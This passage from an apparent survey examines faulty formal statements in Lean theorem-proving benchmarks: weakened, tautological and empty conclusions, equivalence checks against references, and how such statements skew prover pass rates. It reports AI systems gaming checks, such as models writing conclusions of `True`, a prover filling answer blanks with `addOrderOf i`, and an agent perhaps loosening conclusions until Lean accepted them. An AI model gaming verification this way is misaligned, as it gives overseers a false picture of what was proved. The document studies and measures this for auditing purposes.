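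No published experiment appears to have compared a prover trained on a full dataset with one trained on the same dataset minus the statements that a fixed list of tactics can close. DeepSeek-Prover's comparison used equal amounts of data, so it shows that higher-graded statements are better training data than lower-graded ones, but not whether adding the lower-graded statements to the higher-graded ones would help or hurt.

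## Weakened, tautological and empty conclusions

A formal statement is weakened if it follows from the intended theorem by a short argument, but no similarly short argument leads from it back to the theorem. A statement can be weakened even if its hypotheses are consistent, every operation is guarded and it has no one-line proof. Proving it completes only part of the intended work, or none of it.

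Detecting a weakened conclusion requires the source as well as the formal text. Suppose two textbooks contain the same inequality, and the second also asks when equality holds. A translator that drops this question will write the same Lean statement for both, which is faithful to the first book but a weakened version of the second book's problem. A checker that reads only the Lean statement must give both translations the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

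People can also disagree about what counts as "short". Mickus and Petkevičius tighten the hypotheses of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 from a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 to a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. They give no credit for proving the tightened version, because that version excludes every pair with a number below 1. But multiplying a and b by a positive number t multiplies both sides of the inequality by t, so we can scale any two positive numbers until both are at least 1. The original then follows in a few lines, with zero as a separate case. Whether the tightened version counts as weakened depends on whether that argument is short enough.

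### A missing part

The common miniF2F versions of Problem 6 from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad contain only the inequality, without the question of when equality holds. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also print a version by Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, that has both parts. With all the names changed, it reads:

```lean
theorem imo_full (x y z s : ℝ) (hpos : 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z)
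    (hz : z < x + y) (hy : y < x + z) (hx : x < y + z)
    (hs : s = x^2*y*(x - y) + y^2*z*(y - z) + z^2*x*(z - x)) :
    0 ≤ s ∧ (s = 0 ↔ (x = y ∧ y = z)) := by
  sorry
```

Deleting everything after `0 ≤ s` in the conclusion gives the weakened version. The term `(imo_full x y z s hpos hz hy hx hs).1` proves this version, because `.1` selects the first half of an "and". No similar term derives `imo_full` from the weakened version, because `0 ≤ s` doesn't determine whether `s` ever equals 0.

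### One instance in place of a general claim

Another miniF2F problem defines an operation by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ for positive whole numbers and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. In two of the versions that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print, the rule is a hypothesis about a function `s` and the conclusion is `s 2 6 = 100`. They call Harmonic's version, which is just `2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100`, weaker because it omits the general rule.

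The loss is very small, however. Rewriting 2⁶ + 6² = 100 once with the rule gives `s 2 6 = 100`. Since this short argument recovers the original conclusion, the statement does not count as weakened under the definition above. The source exercise itself was only a substitution followed by arithmetic.

An instance loses much more when the source statement covers every number. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², and the instance for n = 10 is 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. `norm_num` can check that, but the calculation doesn't prove the case n = 11. An instance can even be true when the general statement is false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41².

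Mickus and Petkevičius found the same fault in research-level work. They audited a campaign on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI agents formalize mathematics together. The campaign seeks algorithms that multiply n-bit integers in fewer than about n log n steps. Its central statement is that a Turing machine can do this in on the order of n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, so a larger κ means a greater saving.

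In November 2026 the platform marked five of the campaign's ten missions as "Proved". Three of them established their full claims, with κ equal to 2⁻¹⁸², 2⁻¹⁵⁴ and 2⁻¹²⁹. The other two had by far the larger savings, with κ equal to 0.0000367 and 0.000051, but they verified calculations on fixed numerical grids or finite tables instead of the general claim, so their labels overstated the result. Their proofs are valid for the cases they cover, and Mickus and Petkevičius give them partial credit. A single auditor made these judgements, and a second might judge differently.

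### An existential without its constraint

A Sylow p-subgroup of a finite group is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of the prime p that divides the size of the group. A standard exercise asks for a proof that every group with 56 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 56. (A subgroup is normal if it contains gxg⁻¹ whenever it contains x, for every g in the group.) A translator might follow the phrase "for some p" and write:

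```lean
example (G : Type) [Group G] (hG : Nat.card G = 56) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), (P : Subgroup G).Normal := by
  sorry
```

A prover can choose p = 1. Mathlib's definition then requires each element of the subgroup to equal the identity when raised to some power of 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the subgroup contains only the identity and is therefore normal.

Requiring p to be prime would not be enough. The largest power of 5 that divides 56 is 5⁰ = 1, so p = 5 gives the same trivial subgroup. The conclusion needs both conditions:

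```lean
∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ 56 ∧ ∃ P : Sylow p G, (P : Subgroup G).Normal
```

Proving this takes a counting argument. If no Sylow 7-subgroup is normal, the group has eight of them, which together contain 8 × 6 = 48 elements of order 7. The remaining 8 elements must make up the only Sylow 2-subgroup, which is therefore normal.

Mathematicians can miss a constraint of this kind too. *Lean-GAP* includes a formalization that its builders wrote by hand after all of their single-attempt models had failed. In the exercise, R is a discrete valuation ring with maximal ideal M, and one part is to prove that Mⁿ/Mⁿ⁺¹ is a one-dimensional vector space over the field R/M. The Lean conclusion is only that some way of multiplying elements of Mⁿ/Mⁿ⁺¹ by elements of the field makes the quotient a one-dimensional vector space. The intended multiplication is the one that comes from R.

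The difference matters when the field is the real numbers. The plane ℝ² and the line ℝ have the same additive structure, so one can define a nonstandard scalar multiplication that makes the plane one-dimensional. The Lean conclusion would therefore hold even for a space whose ordinary dimension is 2. Adding Mathlib's `IsScalarTower` condition, which ties the new multiplication to the ring's own, would fix the statement.

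### Which omissions weaken a theorem

Leaving out part of a theorem's conclusion makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the same is true of leaving out hypotheses, but a theorem with fewer hypotheses is stronger because it covers more cases.

| Change to "if H then C" | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omit a hypothesis | Stronger, and often false | The 997 points no longer have to be distinct |
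| Add a hypothesis | Weaker | a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 instead of a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 |
| Omit a requirement from the conclusion | Weaker | A normal Sylow p-subgroup, with no condition on p |
| Add a requirement to the conclusion | Stronger, and possibly false | An equality case that the source never mentions |

An omitted hypothesis made the first Lean version of one exercise in *Lean-GAP* false. Part of the claim is that, for an odd prime p, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. This requires n ≥ 2, but the textbook states only that n is positive, and the first Lean version copied that condition. Aristotle found the counterexample n = 1 and p = 3. Lean truncates 1 − 2 to 0, so the exponent is 3⁰ = 1 and the result is 4, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 3.

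Omitting hypotheses can also create a target that the available argument cannot prove. Three of the open Prove2Me missions come from proposals that depend on five unproved assumptions, but their Lean targets omit them. Proving such a target would establish the proposal, but the proposal's own argument cannot prove the target without the assumptions.

Omitting a condition can weaken one part of a statement and strengthen another. The claim that m is the smallest number with properties P and Q means that m has both properties and no smaller number has both. Dropping Q weakens the first part and strengthens the second. 12 is the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, but without the word "positive" the claim is false, because 0 is smaller and also divisible by both.

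### Tautologies and conclusions with no content

A conclusion can be so weak that proving it takes no mathematics. *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to prove that addition is commutative, a + b = b + a, but states a + b = a + b instead. The printed proof cites `add_comm`, Mathlib's theorem that addition is commutative, although `rfl` would have been enough. A proof that cites the right theorem is therefore no evidence that the statement is the intended one.

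Sometimes the prover can create the tautology itself. For an exercise that asks for the order of each element of ℤ/12ℤ, GPT-5 wrote the answers into the statement, so a prover would only have to check them. *Lean-GAP* replaces the answers with blanks for the prover to fill in. But a prover can fill each blank with `addOrderOf i`, which means "the order of i", and the theorem then reduces to "the order of i is the order of i". To prevent this, *Lean-GAP* includes a script that checks submitted answers against requirements specific to each problem.

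They also listed eleven suspicious patterns, labelled C1 to C11, and counted them in the output of five models on 1,966 algebra exercises. A declaration that matches two patterns counts toward both.

| Pattern | GPT-5 | Gemma4-31B | Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: the conclusion is `True` | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| C2: a free parameter stands in for the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
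| C3: placeholder text remains | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C4: a hypothesis is just `True` | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C5: the conclusion is `True` and has a finished proof | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| C6: a central concept is defined as `True` | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C7: some x exists, with no condition on x | 54 | 6 | 66 | 27 | 2 |
| C8: the conclusion is "P or not P" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C9: a definition is left as `sorry` | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
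| C10 and C11: `sorry` stands for a value or for one side of an equivalence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of declarations with any pattern | 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 4.6% |

The most common pattern is C7, with 155 of the 359 matches. A typical case is `∃ x : ℕ, True`, whose whole proof is `⟨0, trivial⟩`. DeepSeek-R1 more often wrote just `True`.

Not every pattern on the list makes a theorem weaker. C4 replaces a real hypothesis with `True`, which removes a condition and makes the theorem stronger, although *Lean-GAP* describes it as a weakening. C6 makes a theorem empty if the concept appears in the conclusion, but stronger if it appears as a hypothesis. The example for C2, `M ∈ B ↔ answer`, is false, because a theorem must hold for every value of its parameters and this one fails when `answer` is the negation of `M ∈ B`. *Lean-GAP* calls it vacuously true because `answer` could be `M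 ∈ B`.

Simple text searches can find these patterns without the source, because no sensible exercise asks for a proof of `True`. Less obvious cases require a comparison with the source, so the builders had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge the files, including files from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, against the exercises. The judge marked conclusions as weaker than the exercise 984 times and as stronger only 29 times. Nobody calibrated the judge against experts, so the imbalance is more informative than the totals.

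Codex had the most conclusions marked as too weak, 338 in 1,989 files. It revised each file until Lean accepted it or the attempts ran out. Vaguer conclusions may be easier to get accepted, which would explain the high number, but the builders did not test this.

### Erdős Problem 124

Sometimes the weak wording comes from the source. Paul Erdős posed many mathematical problems, and around May 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom set up a website to collect them, according to Boris Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a December 2025 guest post on the Xena blog. Shortly before that post, Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, which found a proof and wrote it in Lean without human help.

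The problem concerns sets of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For these three, the question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excludes small powers, including d⁰ = 1, and requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor. Two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997 leave out these restrictions.

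Allowing the power 1 makes the problem easy. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order of size are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, .... By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from such a list if the list starts with 1 and each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones. For any entry x and any chosen number d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the entries below x add up to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires. Without the power 1, the list starts with 3 and the criterion does not apply.

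Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". The omitted ban on small powers limits the sums that the conclusion may use, so lifting it made the claim weaker, not stronger as the word "hypothesis" might suggest. Mindplex also quotes Alexeev, who believed that the Lean statement was faithful to a strengthening of the problem on the website. Tao and Alexeev can both be right, because they compare the theorem with different versions of the problem.

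Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, brought the result to the Lean community's forum, where members discussed whether it counted as a solution. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had posed this version of the problem in at least one source. He also noted that the 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that it had been overlooked there.

The case against rests mainly on the low difficulty of Problem 124. Bloom put it at the level of a competition problem, and pointed out that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody has seriously tried it. It might have appeared in a competition, and so in Aristotle's training data. He speculated that Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten a harder question, which Aristotle's proof does not appear to address. *Resolution of Erdős problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes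 #728 as the first problem from Bloom's website regarded as fully resolved autonomously by AI, which implies that the earlier solution to Problem 124 was not regarded that way.

Aristotle solved the problem Erdős stated in 1997, but not the one in the 1996 paper. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the Lean statement a misformalization, but according to Bloom it matched at least one of Erdős's versions. The Lean statement would have passed a check against that version, and only someone who knew the 1996 paper could have noticed what was missing.

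### Proving equivalence with a reference

If a trusted formal version of the theorem exists, a prover can try to derive the candidate from this reference and the reference from the candidate. If it derives only the candidate, the candidate may be weakened. If it derives only the reference, the candidate may be stronger than intended.

In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) give "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" as an example of unrelated statements that pass this test when the proofs are unrestricted. When they asked a language model only for proofs that compile, two of their four prompts led it to prove both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs.

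An earlier method, BEq, restricts the search. It adds the assumed statement to the file as a theorem with `sorry` for a proof, then tries `exact?`, followed by a language model that may use only eleven tactics. Its successor, BEq+, replaces the model with fixed strategies. BEq checks that a proof uses the assumed statement by looking for the statement's name in the proof text, and BEq+ does the same, but only for its `exact?` attempt.

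These precautions can fail because a tactic at the end of the proof may close the goal with library facts alone, and because the proof text can name the assumption without using it. Li and colleagues found a pair that BEq+ wrongly accepted even though, in one direction, the assumed statement never appeared in the proof term that Lean checked.

SemantEq specifies in advance which steps may turn one statement into another:

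- Logical rearrangement changes the order or grouping of the parts, for instance by swapping two hypotheses.
- Bridge rewriting replaces a phrase with another that a library theorem equates with it, such as "n is even" with "2 divides n".
- A change of variables adds a variable or substitutes a particular value for one.
- Structural weakening drops half of an "and", adds a hypothesis or makes a similar purely logical move.

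Two statements are equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other. A program identifies the steps in a proof by reading its proof term. Since no step can prove a new fact from scratch, a stronger prover can find more chains without changing what counts as equivalent. The steps also suggest a more exact definition of weakening, in which a chain leads from the intended theorem to the formal statement but not back. The shortened Olympiad problem fits this definition because dropping half of an "and" is one of the allowed steps.

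The definition relies on the library's equations and equivalences connecting statements that mean the same thing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true in Mathlib. For example, one theorem identifies the sums of two squares by their prime factors. Bridge rewriting treats the two descriptions as two wordings of the same statement, although proving that they agree takes real work.

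A rejection shows only that the program found no acceptable proof, not that the statements differ. A candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference will pass. The most serious limitation for synthetic data is that newly translated problems usually have no reference.

Famous theorems are easier to check for weakened or empty conclusions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, that runs to about 17.4 million lines. Mickus and Petkevičius describe how reviewers confirmed that its final statement and definitions matched Mathlib's own `RiemannHypothesis` and ran independent kernels over the proof, without having to read every lemma.

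### Translating the statement back

Back-translation needs no formal reference. Mei and Douglas used it as one of their two language-model checks, comparing the source with an English translation of the Lean statement.

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that translating a formal statement back into natural language can hide errors from the first translation, so that a wrong formal statement appears to match the source. For example, a natural English version of the faulty Lean code in the Sylow exercise is "every group of order 56 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some p". A reader who knows group theory will assume that p is a prime dividing 56, because that is what the phrase normally means. A very literal translation would avoid this but would be harder to compare with the source.

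Wang and colleagues instead train a model to compare the Lean statement with the source directly and to name, locate and correct any error. The model's 28 error categories include statements that are too weak. For training data, they took 17,825 correct pairs of problem and formal statement and had a language model insert errors of chosen kinds. The examples therefore cover every category, but inserted errors may be easier to notice than translators' accidental ones.

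### Testing with later theorems

Kim and colleagues borrow an idea from software engineering, where developers test a component by running the programs that depend on it. They replace a theorem in an existing Lean project with a model's version and recompile every theorem that depends on it, directly or through other theorems. The model's version passes only if all of them compile. In their example, a later theorem uses commutativity to show that if a + b = c + a, then b = c. Its proof compiles with a + b = b + a but fails with the tautology a + b = a + b.

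The benchmark contains 2,206 theorems from five Lean projects, with an average of 41 dependent theorems each. The highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote versions that compiled on their own 80.3% of the time, but only 38.9% passed the full test.

Kim and colleagues treat the failures as errors of meaning, but some may be differences of form. If a later proof uses an equation to replace its left side with its right, swapping the sides can break the proof even though the two equations are equivalent. Reordering a theorem's arguments can also break a later proof. The gap between the two scores is therefore an upper limit on the share of statements that compiled but failed the test because their meaning was wrong.

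A pass is not conclusive either, and Kim and colleagues describe it as evidence without a logical guarantee. Later theorems that use only the inequality in the Olympiad problem will compile without the equality case. A later proof may also cite the theorem but finish with a tactic that could prove the goal without it.

The method also depends on having later theorems that use the one being checked. Kim and colleagues searched existing collections for theorems with enough dependents and found only 12 in evaluation benchmarks and 110 in training sets. Most machine-translated exercises stand alone, so no later proof would break if their conclusions were empty.

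## What worthless statements do to reported success rates

Worthless statements tend to raise a prover's pass rate, and unprovable ones lower it. A benchmark that contains both can therefore give a nearly correct score for one prover and a badly wrong score for another.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a share v of a benchmark's statements is worthless and a prover solves these at rate q. A further share u is unprovable, so the prover solves none of them. The rest are sound, and the prover solves them at rate p. Adding up the solved statements gives the reported pass rate:

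R = (1 − v − u)p + vq

If p = 0.40, v = 0.10, q = 0.95 and u = 0.15, the sound statements contribute 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.300 and the worthless ones 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the reported rate is 0.395. This is only half a percentage point below the prover's true rate of 40%, even though a quarter of the benchmark is faulty.

Subtracting p from both sides shows why:

R − p = v(q − p) − up

The worthless statements add 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055 to the reported success rate, and the unprovable ones subtract 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.060. These errors nearly cancel only for provers with p close to 0.40. The table varies p while keeping the benchmark and q fixed.

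| Rate on sound statements (p) | Reported rate (R) | Worthless share of all solved statements (vq/R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.0% | 56% |
| 40% | 39.5% | 24% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 17% |
| 90% | 77.0% | 12% |

Reported success rates are too high for weak provers and too low for strong ones. The gaps between provers also shrink by a quarter, so a 20-point difference appears as 15 points. Rankings can reverse if the provers differ in q. A prover with p = 0.45 that solves only 40% of the worthless statements would score 0.378, below the 0.395 of the prover in the example, although it is better at the sound problems.

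The last column matters for training because expert iteration trains on the solved statements. Only one in ten statements here is worthless, but about one in four of the statements that the 40% prover solves are worthless.

More attempts per statement raise p and q but cannot help with unprovable statements, so a pass@k curve levels off at 1 − u or below. Someone who didn't know about the unprovable statements could mistake this plateau for a limit of the prover.

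The formula simplifies by using a single q, which in fact varies a lot between kinds of worthless statement, since a weakened statement often still takes some work to prove. It also simplifies by using p, which describes statements that were sound from the start, though repaired statements may be harder or easier than these.

### What the five-benchmark audit counted

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench, whose 325 problems come mostly from textbooks and tutorials. Several of these datasets have more than one version, so they ran their checkers on 13 variants with 10,318 statements in total.

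The checkers produced 4,833 findings. The largest group is 1,518 possible divisions by zero, followed by 796 natural-number subtractions that may truncate, 540 functions such as square roots and logarithms that may receive inputs outside their usual domain, and 538 integer divisions that round. Most of these are warnings, which the checkers issue when they fail to prove a guard. Only 398 findings are certified, meaning Lean has confirmed the fault. The table shows where the certified findings are, and its last column gives the number excluding axioms and counterexamples.

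| Variant | Statements | Findings | Certified | Axioms | Counterexamples | Other certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 0 | 55 | 86 |
| FormalMATH, lite | 425 | 213 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 199 | 5 | 4 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| miniF2F-v2c | 488 | 193 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
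| miniF2F-v2s | 488 | 181 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| miniF2F, Lean 4 port, current | 488 | 135 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| miniF2F, same port, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic, first packaging | 485 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic, second packaging | 485 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| miniF2F, Kimina, test half only | 244 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
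| Total | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 199 | 79 | 120 |

Half of the certified findings are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom doesn't necessarily make a theorem vacuous or false. In the example Ammanamanchi and colleagues print, −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true. The 79 counterexamples belong to u.

Vacuous theorems can therefore account for at most 120 of the 398, and the real number is probably lower. *ATP Checkers*, posted by the account Shashi456, documents the audit's code and explains that a finding also counts as "proven" when the tool shows that a divisor equals 0. Neither the paper nor the documentation gives a separate count of vacuous theorems.

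The variants also overlap. FormalMATH's lite version is a subset of the full one, and the two Harmonic entries contain the same statements split differently into training and test sets. Counting each benchmark once, with the worst version of miniF2F, gives at most 98 certified vacuous statements out of 6,844, or 1.4%. The checker certifies only contradictions it can prove with `omega` and `simp`, so the true share of vacuous statements could be higher.

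The number of warnings is a poor guide to a benchmark's quality. Between the early and current versions of the Lean 4 port of miniF2F, certified findings fell from 13 to 6 while total findings rose from 79 to 135. The counts also depend on how the checkers ran. For ProverBench, the main results list 7 suspicious subtractions, but an appendix on filtering false alarms starts with 89 of them.

### What repairs do to scores

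To see how unprovable statements affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of them from four datasets by hand. The provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. With so few problems the exact rates mean little, but the corrections could only raise them, since no prover can prove a false statement.

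The low success rates show why repairing statements and discarding them affect the score differently. In the worked example, repairing all the unprovable statements would add 6 points to the score if the prover solved them at its usual 40%, but only about 2 if it solved 3 in 20. Discarding them would raise the score from 39.5% to 46.5%, because the remaining worthless statements would make up a larger share of the benchmark.

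Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that pass rates fell when they replaced weakened ProofNet statements with the corrected versions from ProofNet#, but they give no figures.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) provide figures in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. They compared every problem in miniF2F with its formal version and changed more than 300 Lean statements. In miniF2F-v2s, they corrected errors and made each formal statement match its informal text. A harder version, miniF2F-v2c, restores the original competition format, so a prover must find the answer, or pick it from several choices, and prove it.

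They sorted many of the faulty statements into groups. Of the 244 test problems, 45 were "excessively simplified", meaning the goal had changed significantly, 40 were more mildly "simplified", and 13 were unprovable. The table shows how many test problems five provers solved before and after the repair, with 32 attempts each. The last four columns break down the change. The figures for the other 146 problems come from subtraction, which assumes that the three groups do not overlap.

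| Prover | Solved, original | Solved, v2s | Excessively simplified (45) | Simplified (40) | Unprovable (13) | Other (146) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 122 | 100 | −11 | −6 | +4 | −9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 142 | 118 | −20 | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 159 | 144 | −9 | −6 | +5 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 179 | 166 | −10 | −7 | +5 | −1 |
| Goedel-V2 | 200 | 181 | −6 | −4 | +8 | −17 |

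DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B shows both effects in the formula. Restoring the simplified statements reduced the number of problems it solved by 17, or 7 percentage points, and fixing the unprovable ones added 5, or 2 points. Its score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. This drop is smaller than the inflation caused by the simplified statements because the newly provable problems offset part of it.

Goedel-V2 solved 8 of the 13 statements that had been unprovable before repair, but it lost 17 problems among the other 146. Some of those 146 may also have become harder, since Ospanov and colleagues changed far more statements than the three groups contain. Or the model may have learned the old wording, which had been public since 2021. Ospanov and colleagues suspect something similar of translation models, because two specialized ones did worse on the corrected texts while a general-purpose model did better.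 So a drop after repair can't be attributed entirely to the removal of easy statements.

Success rates also depend on whether proofs of oversimplified problems count. In another experiment, Ospanov and colleagues had a translation model write the formal statements for the provers, as in a competition where an AI system receives only the informal problem. When every accepted proof received full credit, the combination of Kimina's translator and Goedel-V2 scored 77.5% on the original test set and 74.2% on v2s. When proofs of oversimplified problems received no credit, the same combination scored 49.2% and 69.7%. Repairing the benchmark therefore lowered the score by about 3 points under lenient marking but raised it by about 20 under strict marking.

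Ospanov and colleagues supply a formal proof for every statement in miniF2F-v2. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) argues that every benchmark should include such proofs, noting that researchers were still finding unprovable theorems in miniF2F in April 2025, four years after its release. Requiring a proof would reduce u to zero but leave v unchanged, because vacuous and weakened statements also have valid proofs.

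The two audits also have an unresolved conflict. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list three counterexamples in each version of miniF2F-v2, but a theorem with a valid proof cannot have a counterexample. Either the checker made mistakes, or the statements it examined differ from the ones with proofs.

### How common faulty statements are in benchmarks

*Ground False* (An et al., 2026) examined 367 ProofNet statements using Lean proof attempts, a language-model judge and human review. It found that 104 (28%) were false and another 100 were not false but still unfaithful, so 56% were false or unfaithful. Some of the second group are still worth proving.

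By these figures, no prover could score more than 72% on the original ProofNet, and a prover that scored 36% might have solved half of the provable statements. The certified counts leave out many of the false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers found counterexamples to only 5 statements in the original ProofNet, about one for every 20 that An and colleagues judged false, although the two groups used different ports of the benchmark.

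False reference statements in a benchmark also distort translation models' scores when the metric is whether a translation is equivalent to the reference. A correct translation then fails, because a true statement is not equivalent to a false one, and a wrong translation can pass if it is also false. An and colleagues find that both effects make translation models look more alike than they are.

They released a corrected version called ProofNet-Verified and ran the same procedure on six other benchmarks. The share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, so one benchmark's rate is a poor guide to another's. They attribute the range mainly to differences in how the benchmarks were curated.

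*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports how much each filter removed. Of the initial machine translations, 92.4% compiled. Several language models then checked each statement by back-translation, and keeping only the statements that all of them approved cut 60.7 percentage points. Removing statements that a prover disproved cut another 1.6 points, leaving 30.1% of the translations. Twelve experts at the level of Olympiad medalists read the remainder and kept 72.09% of it, or 21.7% of the original amount.

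Fewer than a quarter of the statements that compiled made it into the benchmark. Some of the rejected ones were probably fine, because unanimous approval is a strict requirement. The experts' verdict is more informative, because they rejected 28% of the statements that had passed every automatic check. A pipeline with the same filters but no experts would have kept those statements.

Even after expert review, FormalMATH still contains the 55 false statements for which Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers found counterexamples, along with 86 other certified findings. These 86 could make up a noticeable share of a prover's score because scores on FormalMATH are low. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the best prover, Kimina-Prover, solved only 16.46% of the benchmark with 32 attempts per statement. If all 86 were vacuous and Kimina-Prover had solved every one, they would account for 1.5 percentage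 points, almost a tenth of its score. That is the most the certified findings could contribute, and the true figure is probably smaller.

People make such mistakes without any machine translation. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that its builders formalized and reviewed by hand. Repeated audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. Another 7 theorems were false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The builders fixed these problems before release. They also mention FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, which had merged 511 corrections to faulty formalizations by October 2026. One correction can cover several statements, and one statement can need several corrections, so the share of faulty statements isn't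 necessarily 14%.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked published proofs instead of statements. They found no gaps or unexpected axioms in 635 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. Eleven of the Kimina proofs relied on `native_decide`, a tactic that requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs were the benchmark statements with `sorry` in place of a proof.

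Yang and colleagues also estimated how many statements didn't match their sources. Among the test problems that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved, their method classified 15.2% as mismatched, within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found in an earlier project. But the method relies on a model that scores how similar two texts are, and a missing condition such as "p is prime" may hardly change that score. The similar overall rates also don't show that the method and the experts flagged the same statements. So although Lean accepts the proofs, the share of proved statements that are worthless remains uncertain.

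Audits can differ only because they define "faithful" differently. *Fyan* (2026) reviewed the 300 statements of ConsistencyCheck, which were already labelled for whether each matches its source. It accepted a statement only if it restated the source text, apart from conversions that a reader can see at a glance. This moved 56 statements from consistent to inconsistent and none in the other direction, so the stricter rule alone raised the error rate by 19 percentage points. Mei and Douglas tested their checks on several labelled collections, including An and colleagues' verdicts, and likewise warn that the labels don't represent a common standard.

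### What is known about training data

Most of these audits cover benchmarks, which people curate more carefully than training data. Yu and colleagues paid $6.89 per statement, and at that price reviewing all 1.64 million statements in Goedel-Pset would cost more than $11 million. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred would be affordable, but nobody seems to have published counts of each kind of worthless statement from such a sample for Goedel-Pset, Lean Workbook or NuminaMath-LEAN, three widely used training collections.

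*Ax-Prover* (2025) reports that models formalized 19.7% of the problems in NuminaMath-LEAN, and that its prover proved the negation of one of them during testing. The Lean version of that problem states that four different primes, each equal to one of the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, add up to 190. The only primes among those digits are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17. The original problem was evidently about two-digit primes that together use all eight digits, such as 41, 53, 67 and 29, which add up to 190. One example isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

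A low pass rate on a training collection does not by itself indicate a high u. Five samples from *MathlibLemma* contained 94 nontrivial statements that compiled but that no prover had solved in two attempts. Experts proved 79 of them, so most were merely too hard for those provers. In a separate audit of unsolved statements, 25 of the 31 faulty ones were missing hypotheses.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives the most useful estimate of v for machine translations. It tests three open translation models, of the kind used to build large datasets, on competition problems with a definite answer. Each formal statement has a slot for the answer, and provers try to prove it with the correct value and with seven wrong ones. If proofs succeed with two different values, the statement is faulty, perhaps because its hypotheses contradict each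 other or its conclusion is too weak to determine the answer.

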